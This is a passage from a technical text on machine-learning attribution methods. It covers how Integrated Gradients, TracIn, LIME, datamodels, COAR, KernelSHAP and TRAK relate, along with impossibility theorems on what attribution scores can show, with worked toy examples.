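Corners in a function can also make gradient estimates too large. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a corner where it reaches zero, which happens once an example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples because the derivatives contain no information about how close an example is to that corner. Computing the derivatives from a slightly rounded version of the loss raised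 the correlation with the actual changes to 0.95.

SmoothGrad, a feature attribution method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. It was designed to make noisy heat maps clearer, but averaging also reflects how the function behaves near the input. In the ReLU example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 takes *x* below 1 about 16% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.16 instead of 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.02. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

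### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the whole route from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

score of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*.

In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output.

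The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. It corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values, and it holds because the features' small contributions along the route add up to the total change, as they do on Owen's diagonal.

A sum over 20 to 300 points usually comes within 5% of the integral, though Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation network. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

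For the toy function with a zero baseline, the scores are the Shapley values, 4, 2 and 2. Other routes also satisfy completeness but divide the total differently. Introducing *a*, then *b*, then *c* gives 2, 0 and 6, which unfairly gives *b* less than *c*. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values and baselines.

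The Shapley value, which averages over every order of introducing the features, also treats such features equally, so Integrated Gradients is not the only fair method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the uniqueness proofs rely on a class of methods and a path chosen in advance.

The same integral works for components, with the corrupted activation as the baseline and the clean activation as the end point. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to internal neurons, and Zhang and colleagues mention a circuit-finding method that can apply it to directions in activation space that a separate network has learned. If all the heads in one layer move together from baseline to end point, their scores add up to the effect of patching them all at once.

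### TracIn

TracIn follows the network through training instead of moving an input. To first order, a training step on review *z* with learning rate *η* lowers the test loss by the quantity that the in-run version of Data Shapley also uses:

*η* ∇*L*(*z*_test) · ∇*L*(*z*).

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds up this quantity over every step that used *z*. In an idealised version, each step uses one example, which is credited with the actual drop in test loss from that step. The scores then add up to the total drop during training, much as in Integrated Gradients.

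For example, suppose the model that gives every film the same rating starts at 0, and each step moves its rating halfway to the training rating. The test film's rating is 4, and the loss is again half the squared error.

| Order of training ratings | Model's rating | Test loss | Score of the 2 | Score of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6 | 0, 1, 3.5 | 8, 4.5, 0.125 | 3.5 | 4.375 |
| 6, then 2 | 0, 3, 2.5 | 8, 0.5, 1.125 | −0.625 | 7.5 |

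The training rating of 2 is helpful in one order and harmful in the other, and its score does not predict the effect of removing it. In the first order, removing the 2 and training on the 6 alone would raise the test loss by only 0.375, from 0.125 to 0.5. The idealised TracIn score of the 2 is 3.5, because its score includes progress that the 6 would have made anyway.

TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the weights over time, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, so it does not approximate removal in the way the influence function does. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain near copies, such as the planted film reviews, whose joint effect leave-one-out can miss.

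The first-order formula would be far off for steps as large as those in the table. For the first ordering, it gives scores of 4 and 7.5. Real training steps are much smaller. For a digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in test loss at each step.

Replaying every step is impractical, so the usual version, TracInCP, uses only a few saved checkpoints of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues see one benefit, that the scores no longer depend on the order in which a particular run used the examples. But two identical reviews then always get identical scores, because TracInCP takes both gradients at the same checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues call this a limitation that TracIn avoids, but only versions that follow the individual steps avoid it.

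The choice of checkpoints matters because the loss flattens and the gradients shrink late in training, which is called saturation. As a result, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did. In a set of deliberately mislabelled photos, early checkpoints also revealed more errors involving deer and frogs, while later ones revealed more involving trucks.

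### How alike the three paths are

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the Integrated Gradients of training-sample attribution. Both methods add up many small changes. Mukund Sundararajan co-wrote the papers that introduced them, so TracIn is an example of an idea moving from features to training data.

In Integrated Gradients, the researcher chooses a straight line through the space of inputs, and each feature gets credit for the change in output due to its own movement. TracIn uses the path that the network's weights took during training, from their random starting values to the trained model. Each training example gets credit for the steps it caused, rather than for movement along a direction of its own. A different order of examples can lead to a different end point as well as different scores. TracIn needs no baseline, but the researcher can't choose a fairer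 path after training.

For components, Zhang and colleagues list Nanda's gradient estimate of path patching. It takes one gradient per connection and doesn't add up small changes as the component goes from absent to present. Integrated Gradients on activations would fit that cell of the table much better.

### What happens between present and absent

Integrated Gradients gave the toy elements their Shapley values, but a small change to the function breaks the match. Consider

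*v* = 2*a* + 6*ab*²*c*.

When *b* is 0 or 1, *b*² equals *b*, so this function has the same eight on/off values as before. Every removal experiment, on single elements or groups, gives the same result for both functions. The gradient methods don't:

| Method | 2*a* + 6*abc* | 2*a* + 6*ab*²*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8, 6, 6 | 8, 6, 6 |
| Shapley value | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Gradient × input, all present | 8, 6, 6 | 8, 12, 6 |
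| Gradient at zero | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4, 2, 2 | 3.5, 3, 1.5 |

On the diagonal, the new derivatives are 2 + 6*t*³, 12*t*³ and 6*t*³, and the average of *t*³ between 0 and 1 is ¼. Deng and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients divides each term of a polynomial among its elements in proportion to their powers, so *b* gets half of the 6 because it has two of the term's four powers. The Shapley value divides the 6 equally among the elements in the term.

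Raising the power further widens the gap without limit. With *b*¹⁰⁰ in place of *b*², gradient × input gives *b* a score of 600, although removing *b* still changes the output by only 6. Integrated Gradients assigns almost all of the 6 to *b* and almost none to *c*. Removal experiments cannot explain this split, because it depends entirely on how the function behaves when *b* is partly present.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement for the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁ because it sets the minimum all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

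The choice seems less subjective once the target is known. A training example with an importance weight of ½ counts half as much, and a half-darkened photo is still a valid image. But a word can't be half present, because the midpoint between the numbers for "every" and a row of zeros usually corresponds to nothing in the vocabulary. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that even their recommended all-zero baseline isn't a valid text input. If the two polynomials were film-review classifiers, they would give the same output for every combination of "loved", "every" and "minute" that anyone could type, so a user would have little reason to prefer attributions of 3.5, 3 and 1.5 to 4, 2 and 2.

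## Proofs that fitted linear models reproduce other methods

A gradient describes a model at one point, and removing one element compares two outputs. A fitted linear model instead summarises the outputs for many selections of elements. LIME, datamodels and COAR all build one in four steps:

1. Choose a random selection *S* of the elements, and write it as a list of ones for the elements that are present and zeros for the rest.
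2. Record the output, *v*(*S*).
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the weighted sum *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ that comes closest to the recorded outputs, where *z*ᵢ is 1 if element *i* is present and 0 if it is absent.

The slope *w*ᵢ is the score of element *i*, and "closest" usually means with the smallest total squared error. Researchers call the fitted sum a surrogate because it stands in for a function too complicated to inspect.

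### LIME, datamodels and COAR

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain single predictions of any classifier. The elements are words for text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels for images, where absent patches are greyed out. Each sample gets the weight exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original input and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The fit therefore follows the classifier most closely near that input.

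LIME also limits the number of words in the explanation. It chooses the words with lasso, a regression that penalises large slopes and sets many of them to zero, and then refits the slopes for the chosen words without the penalty.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data. But the choice of elements limits what LIME can find. For example, if the elements are image patches, no set of them can explain why a classifier labels sepia photos "retro".

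In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to training data. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10. A machine with eight processors could train about 40,000 classifiers a day. They could reuse the same classifiers for every test photo, fitting only a new regression each time. They used lasso here too, because they expected each prediction to depend on few of the training photos.

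COAR does the same for components. Shah and colleagues set the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero, record the output, and fit the slopes by ordinary least squares with no penalty. The method requires only forward passes through the model. They used 50,000 random ablations for the 2,306 filters of a small image classifier, and 200,000 for a vision transformer divided into 82,944 components.

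| | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | words or image patches | training examples | filters or rows of weights |
| Selections | random sizes, with more weight near the full input | half the training set (also 10%, 20% or 75%) | 90% or 95% of components intact |
| Penalty | at most *K* non-zero slopes | lasso | none |
| One sample takes | one forward pass | one training run | one forward pass |
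| Samples in a published example | 5,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 |

### What the slopes measure

For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, an unweighted linear fit to all eight selections has an intercept of −1.5 and slopes of 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which are the Banzhaf values of *a*, *b* and *c*.

There is a general reason for this. Suppose each element is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then the best slope for one element does not depend on the other slopes. It equals the covariance of *v* and *z*ᵢ divided by the variance of *z*ᵢ, and for an on/off variable this is

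*w*ᵢ = (average *v* when *i* is present) − (average *v* when *i* is absent).

That difference is also the derivative of Owen's multilinear extension when every probability is *p*. An unweighted fit to all selections corresponds to *p* = ½, which gives the Banzhaf value.

The published methods use different values of *p*:

| Chance that an element is present | Similar to | *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc* | *v* = 4 if *b* or *c* is present |
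|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | datamodels on 10% subsets | 2.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0, 3.6, 3.6 |
| 0.5 | datamodels on 50% subsets | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 2, 2 |
| ⅔ | LIME, if each absent element halves the weight | 4.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 0, 1.33, 1.33 |
| 0.9 | COAR with 10% ablated | 6.86, 4.86, 4.86 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |

The LIME row assumes that *D* is the Euclidean distance between lists of ones and zeros. *D*² is then the number of absent elements, so each absent element multiplies the weight by the same factor.

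LIME, datamodels and COAR therefore all fit linear models but would give different scores to the same *v*. Small subsets give higher scores to elements that can replace each other, as in Beta Shapley, and Ilyas and colleagues noticed the same pattern in photos. For one test photo, datamodels fitted on 10% subsets of the training data found a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted on 50% subsets missed. COAR, which leaves nearly all components intact, would give a low score to an attention head if another head can do the same job.

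Ilyas and colleagues also prove a version of the formula for training data. They compare least squares with an earlier influence estimate by Feldman and Zhang, which is a classifier's accuracy when an example is in the training set minus its accuracy when the example is left out. If each model is trained on half the data, the two sets of scores become the same, up to rescaling, as the number of models grows. The proof assumes unlimited models and no penalty on the weights. With the numbers of models they could train, lasso, which adds such a penalty, predicted outputs better than least squares.

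Datamodels and COAR both draw selections of a fixed size, so the data determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. Independent draws avoid this problem. If every selection contains exactly *k* elements, adding 1 to every slope and subtracting *k* from the intercept changes no prediction. For example, the toy function's outputs for selections of two elements are 2, 2 and 0. Slopes of 2, 0 and 0 fit these outputs perfectly, and so do 4, 2 and 2, or 1, −1 and −1, with suitable intercepts.

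With a small lasso penalty, the fitted coefficients would be 2, 0 and 0. COAR has no penalty, so the overall level of the scores, and therefore the sign of a score near zero, may depend on the software that solves the regression, but the ranking does not.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's linear fit but looked for weights that would make the slopes equal Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the formula for these weights, called the Shapley kernel:

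*μ*(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|)],

where C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of selections of that size. With ten elements, a selection of one gets 70 times the weight of a selection of five. This differs from LIME's weights, which fall steadily as elements disappear. The Shapley kernel is high at both ends and low in the middle.

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full selections, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the fit must be exact for both. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes the resulting method as a constrained least-squares regression.

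For the toy function, these conditions set the intercept to 0 and require *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 8. The other six selections have equal weights, and their squared errors add up to

2(*w*₁ − 5)² + 2(*w*₂ − 3)² + 2(*w*₃ − 3)² + a constant.

The slopes 5, 3 and 3 would minimise this, but they add up to 11. The closest slopes that add up to 8 are 4, 2 and 2, which are the Shapley values. With three elements, the Banzhaf and Shapley fits therefore differ only because the Shapley line is forced through the two end points.

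This makes the fit less accurate elsewhere. The Shapley fit has a total squared error of 60 over the eight selections, compared with 18 for the Banzhaf fit. For example, the Shapley fit predicts 6 when *a* and *b* are present, but the output is 2. KernelSHAP's scores add up to the output by design, so someone who wants to predict the effect of removing several elements may do better with a different weighting.

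The fitted regression matches Shapley values exactly only when it uses every selection of features, but Lundberg and Lee showed in simulations in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) that far fewer selections can be enough. On two decision trees, one of which used only 3 of its 100 features, a penalised regression estimated Shapley values more accurately than random orderings did. They also showed that LIME's kernel and the Shapley kernel divide non-linear effects quite differently.

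### TRAK

Datamodels need a training run for each sample, which is unaffordable for large networks. TRAK avoids most of this by making the network itself linear, as Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) explain in *TRAK*:

1. **Linearise.** They replace the output with its first-order expansion around the trained weights θ\*, *f*(*z*; θ) ≈ *f*(*z*; θ\*) + ∇*f*(*z*; θ\*) · (θ − θ\*). The result is linear in the weights, with the gradient playing the part of the input. For a classifier, training it is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model.
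2. **Compress.** Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. Multiplying it by a random matrix gives a much shorter vector φ, and dot products between gradients stay nearly the same.
3. **Estimate leave-one-out effects.** Statisticians have long had a formula that approximates the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression. A simplified version gives training example *i* the score φ(*z*)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), where the rows of Φ are the training examples' compressed gradients and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label.
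4. **Average.** They repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. **Threshold.** They set small scores to zero and shrink the others towards zero.

If φ had only one entry, the score would be φ(*z*)φᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / Σφⱼ². A training review would score highly if its gradient pointed the same way as the test review's, if the model was not confident of its label, and if few other reviews had large gradients.

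The factor 1 − *p*ᵢ gives TRAK the same saturation problem that GradDot has at the final weights. Averaging over models trained on random subsets helps, because some of them never trained on that review and may give its label a lower probability. Park and colleagues introduced the subsets mainly to deal with duplicates and other redundancy in the data.

Park and colleagues note that the formula in step 3 can also be derived from the influence function, using a standard approximation to the Hessian. TRAK is therefore mathematically closer to influence functions than to datamodels, although Zhang and colleagues list it with datamodels under linear approximation. TRAK and datamodels do have the same goal, since Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an accurate "oracle" that takes a great deal of computation, and choose TRAK's threshold by how well its scores predict the outputs of models trained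 on subsets.

### Local function approximation

Han and colleagues, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea of a linear fit to gradient methods for input features. They define local function approximation as a search for the simple model *g* that best imitates the network *f* around an input *x*₀:

*g*\* = the *g* in 𝒢 that minimises the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, *ξ*) over *ξ* drawn from 𝒵.

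Here 𝒢 is a class of simple models, such as linear ones. The neighbourhood 𝒵 is a distribution of random perturbations *ξ*, which are either added to *x*₀ or multiplied by it. The loss ℓ measures how far *g* is from *f*, and must be zero only when the two agree everywhere in the neighbourhood.

They use two losses. Squared error compares outputs, as in LIME. Gradient matching compares slopes:

ℓ = ‖∇*f* − ∇*g*‖²,

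with both gradients taken with respect to *ξ*. It cannot detect a constant difference between *f* and *g*, so it determines the slopes of *g* but not the intercept.

Two theorems and a definition place eight methods in this framework, all with a linear *g*:

| Method | How *ξ* changes the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| Vanilla gradients | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | gradient matching |
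| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | multiplies the input by a random number close to 1 | gradient matching |
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | squared error |
| LIME | switches features off, with exponential weights | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | squared error |

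The proof of the theorem about gradient methods uses the fact that a linear *g* has the same gradient *w* everywhere. Fitting *g* therefore means choosing *w* to minimise the average of ‖∇*f* − *w*‖². The mean minimises average squared distance, so *w* is the average gradient. This average is SmoothGrad when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If the input is multiplied instead, the chain rule introduces a factor of *x*₀, giving Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Shrinking the noise, or keeping the multiplier near 1, gives the two plain gradient methods.

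In the multiplicative case, Integrated Gradients needs the same random number for every feature because it follows a straight line from the baseline. If each feature had its own random number, the toy function's average gradients would be 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5 instead of 4, 2 and 2, and the fit would give Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values.

The theorem about on/off methods holds mostly by definition for LIME and KernelSHAP, since both already minimise a weighted squared error. The proof only has to show that weighting evenly drawn selections has the same effect on average as drawing selections in proportion to their weights. The theorem describes a slightly idealised LIME, though. Ribeiro and colleagues' version first chooses the number of elements at random, which makes very small and very large selections more common than they would be if selections were drawn evenly, and it also limits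 the number of words.

Occlusion fits the framework least well. For each feature, Han and colleagues fit *g* to predict the drop in output when that feature is absent. There are as many slopes as drops, so the fit is perfect and the slopes are the leave-one-out scores. This construction could reproduce any list of scores. It also breaks the framework's condition on the loss. For the toy function, slopes of 8, 6 and 6 give a loss of zero, but *g* then equals 8 when only *a* is present, while the true output is 2.

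### C-LIME and SmoothGrad

C-LIME uses only a model's outputs, yet it can match SmoothGrad, which uses only gradients. C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, records the outputs and fits a linear model with no distance weights and no penalty. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that C-LIME's expected slopes equal SmoothGrad's average gradients if both methods use the same noise.

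With noise of variance *σ*² in each feature, least squares gives slopes of E[*ξf*(*x*₀ + *ξ*)]/*σ*². A result in probability theory called Stein's lemma states that, for Gaussian noise,

E[*ξf*(*x*₀ + *ξ*)] = *σ*² E[∇*f*(*x*₀ + *ξ*)].

Dividing by *σ*² leaves the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad.

The saturated function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) gives a simple check. At *x* = 2, with a standard deviation of 1, SmoothGrad's score was 0.16. A line fitted to outputs at the same noisy inputs has the same expected slope, and fitting it requires no gradients. Users can therefore estimate SmoothGrad from outputs alone when they can query a model but not inspect its internals. With a finite number of samples, the two estimates will differ.

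Agarwal and colleagues used the equivalence to prove that both methods are robust, meaning that their explanations change little between nearby inputs. Han and colleagues later derived the same equivalence in a different way.

### Tests of the framework

Han and colleagues compared the standard versions of seven of the eight methods, all except C-LIME, with their own versions built from the framework. The standard versions came from Captum, a software library from Meta. Both versions explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points. One dataset had 20 features of countries, used to predict life expectancy, and the other had 24 features of credit applications. For a neural network with three hidden layers, each method's scores were closest to those of its counterpart in the framework.

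This mainly checks the code and whether the samples were large enough, since the theorems already imply the match. It doesn't show how many samples the fitted versions would need for a photo or a long review.

The scores also fell into two groups, with SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients in one and the other five methods in the other. The groups differ mostly because their scores are in different units. For a linear model with coefficient *w* and feature value *x*, the first two methods return *w* and the other five return *w* × *x*.

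Because of this difference, Han and colleagues recommend methods that add noise when features are continuous. They argue that if *f* is itself a linear model, a good method should recover it. But anyone who knows *x* can convert between *w* and *w* × *x*, unless *x* is zero, so the scores seem to differ more in what they measure than in accuracy. *w* measures the effect of a small change in the feature, and *w* × *x* measures the feature's contribution compared with zero.

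Han and colleagues' other argument is stronger. Suppose *f*(*x*) = sin(*wx*) and *wx*₀ is a multiple of π. The output is then zero both at *x*₀ and when the feature is absent, so on/off methods give the feature a score of zero even though the output varies in between. This cannot happen with features that can only be on or off, and for those they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

The framework also helps explain why methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two fits to different neighbourhoods can differ and both be correct, and Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood if *f* is more complex than *g*. They exclude several popular methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT,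 which do not fit their definition.

### Extending the proofs to training data and components

All eight of these methods score input features. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the framework, hypothesize without a proof that it may also cover data and component attribution. They propose that data attribution methods approximate the model's weights as a function of the training data, and that component attribution methods approximate the model's predictions as a function of its components.

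The proposal for training data doesn't quite match the methods, because datamodels approximate an output for one test example and don't predict the network's weights. The extension works better if *v*(*S*) is the function to approximate for all three targets.

The on/off half of the proof then carries over unchanged, because the formula for the slopes uses only the numbers *v*(*S*), whether *S* contains words, reviews or heads. A least-squares fit with *p* = ½ therefore gives Data Banzhaf scores for training examples, and the Shapley kernel gives Data Shapley or Neuron Shapley scores. Ilyas and colleagues had already proved one case for training data in 2022, with their result on half-size subsets. The experimenter still has to define *v*, by choosing an ablation for components or by averaging over random seeds for training data.

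Gradient methods need a function that is also defined between absent and present:

- **Components.** Add a fraction *ξ*ₖ of the difference between the clean and corrupted activations to component *k* during the corrupted run. Setting *ξ*ₖ to 1 for one component gives activation patching. Gradient matching near zero gives attribution patching, by the same argument as for gradient × input.
- **Training examples.** Multiply each example's loss by an importance weight *ξ*ⱼ. Gradient matching near 1 gives the influence function, under the same conditions as Koh and Liang's derivation.

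To first order, a linear fit to the drop in test loss within a single training step gives exactly TracIn's terms for that step. TracIn sums these terms over training steps and, like the in-run version of Data Shapley, does not account for how early examples change what the model learns from later ones. The total therefore may not be the best linear fit to the results of retraining on different subsets.

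## Theorems on what attribution scores cannot show

Several theorems limit what we can infer from attribution scores. Proofs that two methods give the same scores do not address this question. Most of the theorems concern input features, but parts of their reasoning also apply to training examples and components.

### A linear fit that works in one place

Han and colleagues derive the mildest of these limits from their local function approximation framework. They measure how far a network *f* is from a class 𝒢 of simple models by the worst error of the best simple model:

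*d*(*f*, 𝒢) = min over *g* in 𝒢 of the maximum over *x* of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*).

Suppose an explanation *g*\* has an error of at most *ε* throughout one neighbourhood. The no-free-lunch theorem states that there is always another neighbourhood in which the worst error of *g*\* is at least *d*(*f*, 𝒢). Since *g*\* belongs to 𝒢, its worst error over all inputs can't be smaller than *d*(*f*, 𝒢), so it is enough to choose a neighbourhood that contains the input where that error occurs.

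For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, every linear explanation is off by at least 2 for some selection. The linear model −2 + 4*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* attains this minimum and is off by 2 for five of the eight selections. The linear model with the leave-one-out scores as slopes, 8*a* + 6*b* + 6*c* − 12, is exact for the full selection and whenever exactly one input is removed, but it gives −12 instead of 0 when nothing is present.

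The theorem assumes nothing about the form of 𝒢 or the first neighbourhood, so it also holds when the elements are reviews or heads. It is uninformative when *f* itself belongs to 𝒢, because *d* is then zero. It also does not show where the second neighbourhood lies, which may be somewhere no user cares about. Han and colleagues conclude that no explanation is best until someone specifies a neighbourhood.

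### One score, opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger result about the neighbourhood that users usually do care about, the one around the input itself. It covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

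SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A complete method's score for a feature does not show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. For example, two models each have one feature, *x*, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first outputs *x*. The second outputs 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and 2 − *x* after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. Kumar and colleagues' one-feature example shows the same problem.

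The general proof works the same way. We choose any behaviour near the input and any score, then take a model that depends on only one feature and has that behaviour. By linearity and completeness, that feature's score is the output minus the average baseline output. We can change the model far from the input until that average gives the chosen score, so any behaviour near the input can come with any score.

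This result requires some baseline values outside the neighbourhood, and models flexible enough for their slope to change. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not. The feature must also be continuous, or at least take more than a few values.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. A user sees only the scores and must decide which of two behaviours the model has. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct answer for the worst-case model with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem is that

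specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and a coin flip already achieves 1. Because both terms describe worst cases, the theorem alone doesn't show that scores mislead people often.

Two further results suggest that they do. For models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at *x* = 1 in a quarter to a half of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the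 three image datasets. However, the image test treated single pixels as features, and few users want to know about individual pixels.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) represent what the user already knows about the model as a class of functions it might be. The prediction for one input narrows this class, and the explanation may narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, it excludes some pattern of outputs on that sample that the prediction alone would have allowed.

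Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope. Altering the function in a tiny region around an input can change the slope there without changing the outputs on any finite sample. If the slope can change only at a limited rate, a different slope at the input forces different outputs nearby, so the gradient becomes informative.

For SHAP, the corresponding condition is that the model is a decision tree of limited depth. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. With continuous data, a random sample almost never contains such inputs, and a tree of unlimited depth can give each sampled input its own tiny leaf without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* leaves, so it cannot do this when the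 sample is large enough, and SHAP is therefore informative.

SHAP remains uninformative about other inputs even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. This is surprising because, for such a model, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at the given input exactly.

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. But the standard is strict, since an explanation counts only if it excludes something with certainty. If the model could be any differentiable function, even a million of its own predictions wouldn't exclude any output for a new input. Part of the problem is therefore the difficulty of drawing conclusions from finite evidence of any kind. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work, and their theorems cover only tabular data.

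Their condition on gradients also shows a gap in the defence of gradients by Bilodeau and colleagues, who state that a gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, with the same radius for all differentiable models. This claim needs a limit on how fast slopes change, because a model can be flat at the input and rise sharply just inside that radius.

Limiting a model's complexity doesn't make an attribution score useful for every purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility result still holds when there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. An informative score rules out some possibilities, but they may not be the ones the user asked about.

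### Present or absent elements

Words, reviews and heads that are either present or absent don't meet the conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The paper's opening example may not meet them either, because it concerns eligibility criteria for clinical trials, which are either applied or dropped. In that example, Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

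The inference can still fail because each element gets only one number. In *v* = *b* − 2*ab*, element *b* adds 1 when *a* is absent and subtracts 1 when *a* is present. Its Shapley value is 0, although removing it always changes the output. With ten elements, the ten Shapley values leave 1,013 of the 1,023 free values of *v* undetermined. This limit applies to feature, data and component attribution, and more computation can't remove it.

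It matters when people use scores to choose training data. Compare two value functions for three reviews:

| Value function | Shapley values | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* | 4, 2, 2 | *a* with either other, worth 6 |
| 4*a* − *b* − *c* + 6*bc* | 4, 2, 2 | *b* and *c*, worth 4 |

No rule that uses only the scores can choose the best pair in both cases. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) treats such choices as the kind of test that Bilodeau and colleagues use, and assumes exact Shapley values so that estimation error can't explain a poor choice. It cites several studies in which selection by Data Shapley was close to random for particular datasets, performance measures and budgets.

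*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) defends Data Shapley by splitting validation accuracy into simpler value functions for which Shapley values do guide selection well. It also cites evidence that Data Shapley works well when some of the data are noisy or low-quality. Finding bad examples is easier than finding the best combination of good ones.

### When the effects of training examples don't add up

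Datamodels and influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their scores. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) derive the exact error of these predictions. They write the model's output as a Fourier expansion, which is a sum of separate terms for single examples, pairs, triples and so on. The mean squared error of the best additive datamodel equals the sum of the squared coefficients for all groups of two or more examples.

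For the toy function, with each element present half the time, the three pairs and the one triple each have a coefficient of 0.75. The error is 4 × 0.75² = 2.25, which equals the Banzhaf fit's total squared error of 18 divided by the eight selections.

Adding up individual scores can greatly underestimate a group's effect when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose a test review gets the right label whenever at least 6 of 11 related training reviews are present, and each is present with probability 0.9. A single review changes the label only if exactly five of the other ten are present, so its average influence is about 0.0015. The scores of six reviews add up to about 0.009, but deleting those six lowers the chance of the right label from 0.9997 to 0. Saunshi and colleagues prove that in threshold cases like this, the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

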